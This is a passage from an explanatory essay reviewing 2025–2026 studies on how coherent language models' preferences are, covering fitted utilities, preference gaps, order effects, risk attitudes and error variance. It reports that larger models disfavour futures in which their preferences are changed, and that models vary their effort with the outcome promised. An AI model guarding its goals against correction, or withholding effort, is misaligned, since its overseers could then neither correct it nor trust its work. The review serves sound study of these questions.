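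Other agents ask when they are uncertain enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a rule under which an agent asks a question only if the information it expects to gain outweighs the burden of the interaction. A rule based on utility can lead to different choices. The courier would learn most from an answer when q is 0.5, because it is then least able to predict the answer. But an answer is worth nearly twice as much to the courier when q is 0.896, because the answer is then more likely to change the route. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding out exactly what a user wants from getting them a good result.

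To predict whether an agent will ask about its goal, an observer therefore needs to know which goals it considers possible, how uncertain it is among them, and what downsides it sees in asking. An agent booking a flight might be unsure whether the traveller cares more about price or departure time, and ask about that. If it has never considered that the traveller might use a wheelchair, it will see no value in asking about access.

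## How coherent the preferences of language models are

We could predict the courier's choices because we knew its utilities. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers try to infer one from the model's answers. If the inferred function also predicts answers the researchers didn't use to infer it, the model's preferences are at least roughly coherent.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

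In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes in about a sentence each, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the two outcomes in both orders, and counted how often the model picked each one.

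They then look for utilities that reproduce the counts. Models sometimes contradict themselves, so each outcome x gets a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The fit treats each answer as if the model drew one utility from each curve and chose the higher, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose the first 92% of the time. The last step is to check pairs that the researchers had set aside. The fit is right about a pair if the outcome with the higher mean is the one the model chose more often, so guessing would be right half the time.

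The distances between utilities here come from how often the model's answers contradict each other, rather than from choices between lotteries as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. A model that always gave the same answers would therefore reveal only a ranking. Whether a model maximises *expected* utility has to be tested separately.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o. The fitted utilities predicted choices better for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that answered by tossing a coin. In more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save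 from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems that are more coherent in larger models. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This fits the prediction that agents prefer to keep their goals, although it doesn't show that the models would resist changes to them.

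The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list often differ greatly in value. A model can rank such outcomes consistently even if its preferences between similar outcomes are inconsistent.

### Gaps that a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively, and they treat this as a rough sign that the models' preferences are complete. But a model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B", so its answers can look much like those of a model without one.

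An agent might always choose an egg with a dollar over a plain egg, but pick at random between a wedding album and either egg. No single number for the album's utility fits these choices, but a bell curve does if it is wide enough to cover both eggs. The album then beats each egg about half the time, and the gap in the agent's preferences shows up only as a large standard deviation, σ. Adding an album with a dollar exposes the gap, because the agent always chooses it over the plain album. Both albums would need wide curves to fit the random choices against the eggs, but with such curves the better album would beat the plain one only slightly more than half the time. To find gaps, researchers therefore need to include slightly improved versions of the same outcomes.

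*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on all four axioms, and models could answer "Indifferent" to some of the questions. They satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before answering, but their answers can be hard to interpret. Offered $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

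### Making an outcome slightly better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Each ladder has seven versions of an outcome, each better than the last in quality rather than quantity. A ladder could run from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked their order.

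The researchers compared every version with the same 30 statements, asking each question 20 times, half in each order. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over a given statement at least as often as before. For example, a model passes if it chooses the seven versions, from worst to best, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time. It fails if the fifth figure drops to 48%, below the fourth.

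Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of these sequences passed on average. Yet when the researchers asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. The pass rates for models tested both with and without reasoning were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
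| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, from March 2026, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the mid-sized model did best. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

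These results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability. But Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The leading models as of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, are also much more capable than any in the table and could behave differently.

The test is harsh because a single dip fails a whole sequence. If dips were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about 8% of steps. An outcome's place on its ladder also helped predict held-out choices for 95% of ladders, so the models were responding to the improvements. But the test is also lenient, since a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Opus 4.6's average rates barely rose from the bottom of the ladders to the top, so some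 of its high score may come from sequences in which it rejected every version.

A dip doesn't always reveal contradictory preferences. Ajayi and colleagues reason that a model that chooses A over B, and then B over an improved A, has circular preferences. But a model with a gap between A and B could make both choices arbitrarily, without ever preferring B. Forced choices don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a single utility function that values the improved A above the original would mispredict one of the two choices.

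### Wording, order and more than one ranking

Models' choices can also depend on how a question is laid out. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, released between June 2024 (Gemma 2 9B) and 2026 (Gemma 4 31B), to choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation. When the two investments were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. On a scale where 1 means no favouritism, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1.

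The effect of option order is harmless when the options are the same, but it can decide a close choice. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers removes the effect from the fitted utilities but not from the model's next answer, so an observer predicting a single close choice needs to know which option comes first.

Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed the models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing a third lottery into both options. But the models always chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1 for several others.

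If the remaining inconsistencies were random noise around one ranking, asking more questions would average them out. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models from September 2024 to spring 2026. The models compared pairs of jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies were larger than noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

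Their statistical test assumes that the noise is the same for every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. But varying noise wouldn't explain a real cycle. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so the majority preferences follow the order of the means and can't form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had several rankings and used one for each answer. The courier's circular preferences arose similarly, from separate rankings of three roads by speed, cost and safety. If the courier picked one of those rankings at random for each answer, it would choose the fast road over the slow one, the slow road over the coast road, and the coast road over the fast one, each two-thirds of the time. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well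 as a single ranking. The mixture helped most with the half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

Some of the moral rankings look like different sets of values, but models also needed several rankings for factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, third among the 50 US cities in some of its rankings and 41st in another. This inconsistency comes from confusion about Denver rather than conflicting values, and some moral inconsistencies could have a similar cause.

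Other tests give equally mixed results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of moral choices, and 36 of the 60 sets of answers were each consistent with a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12. Incoherence also affects agents that use a language model to estimate what somebody else wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of people's preferences, such as how much someone would pay for a flight, a hotel or an apartment. No single utility function came close to reproducing the numbers.

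### Choices under risk

Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's investment choices with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and a positive β means that the model is averse to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. The difference matters. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 6% and 15%:

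| | Riskier investment | Safer investment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B (β = 0.003) | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.011) | −1.0 | 3.1 |

The formula predicts that Qwen3 14B will usually take the riskier investment and Ministral 3 8B the safer one. Buchanan and Foster also changed Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk by training it towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices closely matched those values.

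Tak and colleagues got a different result for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. When it reasoned before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum, with no sign of risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason first. The two studies also used different tasks and model sizes, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, utilities measured from instant answers may not predict what the same model will choose after reasoning.

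Even with reasoning, Qwen3-4B departed from expected utility in some ways. It tended to prefer a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds. An agent that prefers the known odds whichever side of the bet wins can't be using a single probability for the unknown odds. Qwen3-4B's choices were also easy to shift. Tak and colleagues found that it almost never gambled, however good the odds, when prompted to act as a frightened person.

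### Whether preferences change behaviour

All these tests ask models what they would choose, but the choices have no consequences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences affect what models do. The seven models tested, all from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

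They first fitted utilities in four domains. Three concerned saving various numbers of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. The fourth was a list of government policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for each of the 28 combinations of model and domain.

Many of these choices were easy because one option saved far more lives than the other. Within any one religion, nationality or species, fitted utility rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved. Ajayi and colleagues deliberately left out such differences in quantity, which may be one reason they found less coherence. But the fits also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, which involved no such quantities.

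Next, Zhou and Ackerman entered the models in imaginary competitions to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which entry in each of the 8,400 pairs was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

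Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice. Leaving out ties, the results were:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry wins |
|---|---|---|
| Promises an outcome the model ranked high | Promises an outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make a great effort | Doesn't urge effort | 76.8% |
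| Calls the model a world-class writer or translator | Calls it a skilled one | 61.2% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no clear difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but urging the models to make an effort did for 25 of them. The preferred outcome still made no clear difference when the differences in utility were larger or when the models could reason before writing their essays.

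An expected utility maximiser would write equally good entries in both versions if writing well had no downside for it, because it would do its best even for an outcome it liked only a little. This doesn't explain the models' results, because they weren't doing their best. Urging them to try harder improved their work over the ordinary prompt, while a preferred outcome did not.

A model might also doubt that the sponsor would pay, in which case its preferences would give it little reason to try harder. The experiment didn't measure whether models believed the promise. The results for harmful outcomes show that a promise can affect a model's work, but Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. The effect may therefore come from that training rather than from a general tendency to work towards preferred outcomes.

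Stated preferences can still predict some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice is much more like answering a question about preferences than writing a better essay is. For now, a fitted utility function seems most useful for predicting choices similar to those used to fit it. If GPT-5.4 mini ranks one policy above another, we can expect it to say so again, but not to translate a Chinese passage more carefully to bring that policy about.

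### Consistent and random errors

Another way to study coherence is to ask whether a model fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers vary around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. For example, these three couriers should all arrive at noon, and all have an average squared error of 100:

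| When the courier arrives | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes late | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 or 14 minutes late, equally often | 64 | 36 | 36% |
| 10 minutes early or 10 minutes late, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The first courier could be aiming for ten past twelve. The third doesn't seem to be aiming for any wrong time.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more varied errors, although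 they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that reasoning makes preferences more coherent, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question. When they gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

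Model size had mixed effects on coherence. As Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest ones. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

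Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will more often look like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a reasonable extrapolation for tasks like theirs, but it doesn't show that the models lack stable preferences, because a model that always aims for the right answer but sometimes has to guess will have high variance too. Random errors are also easier to correct when several attempts are possible, though an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt. Averaging o4-mini's answers over many attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged.

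Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and they believe that the training objectives matched them. When developers specify the wrong objective, better training can reduce random errors and failures to learn that objective, but it doesn't correct the objective itself. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from the wrong objective would then dominate. For example, the courier whose operators forgot about breakage takes the fast route every time, so none of its error in choosing a route is random.
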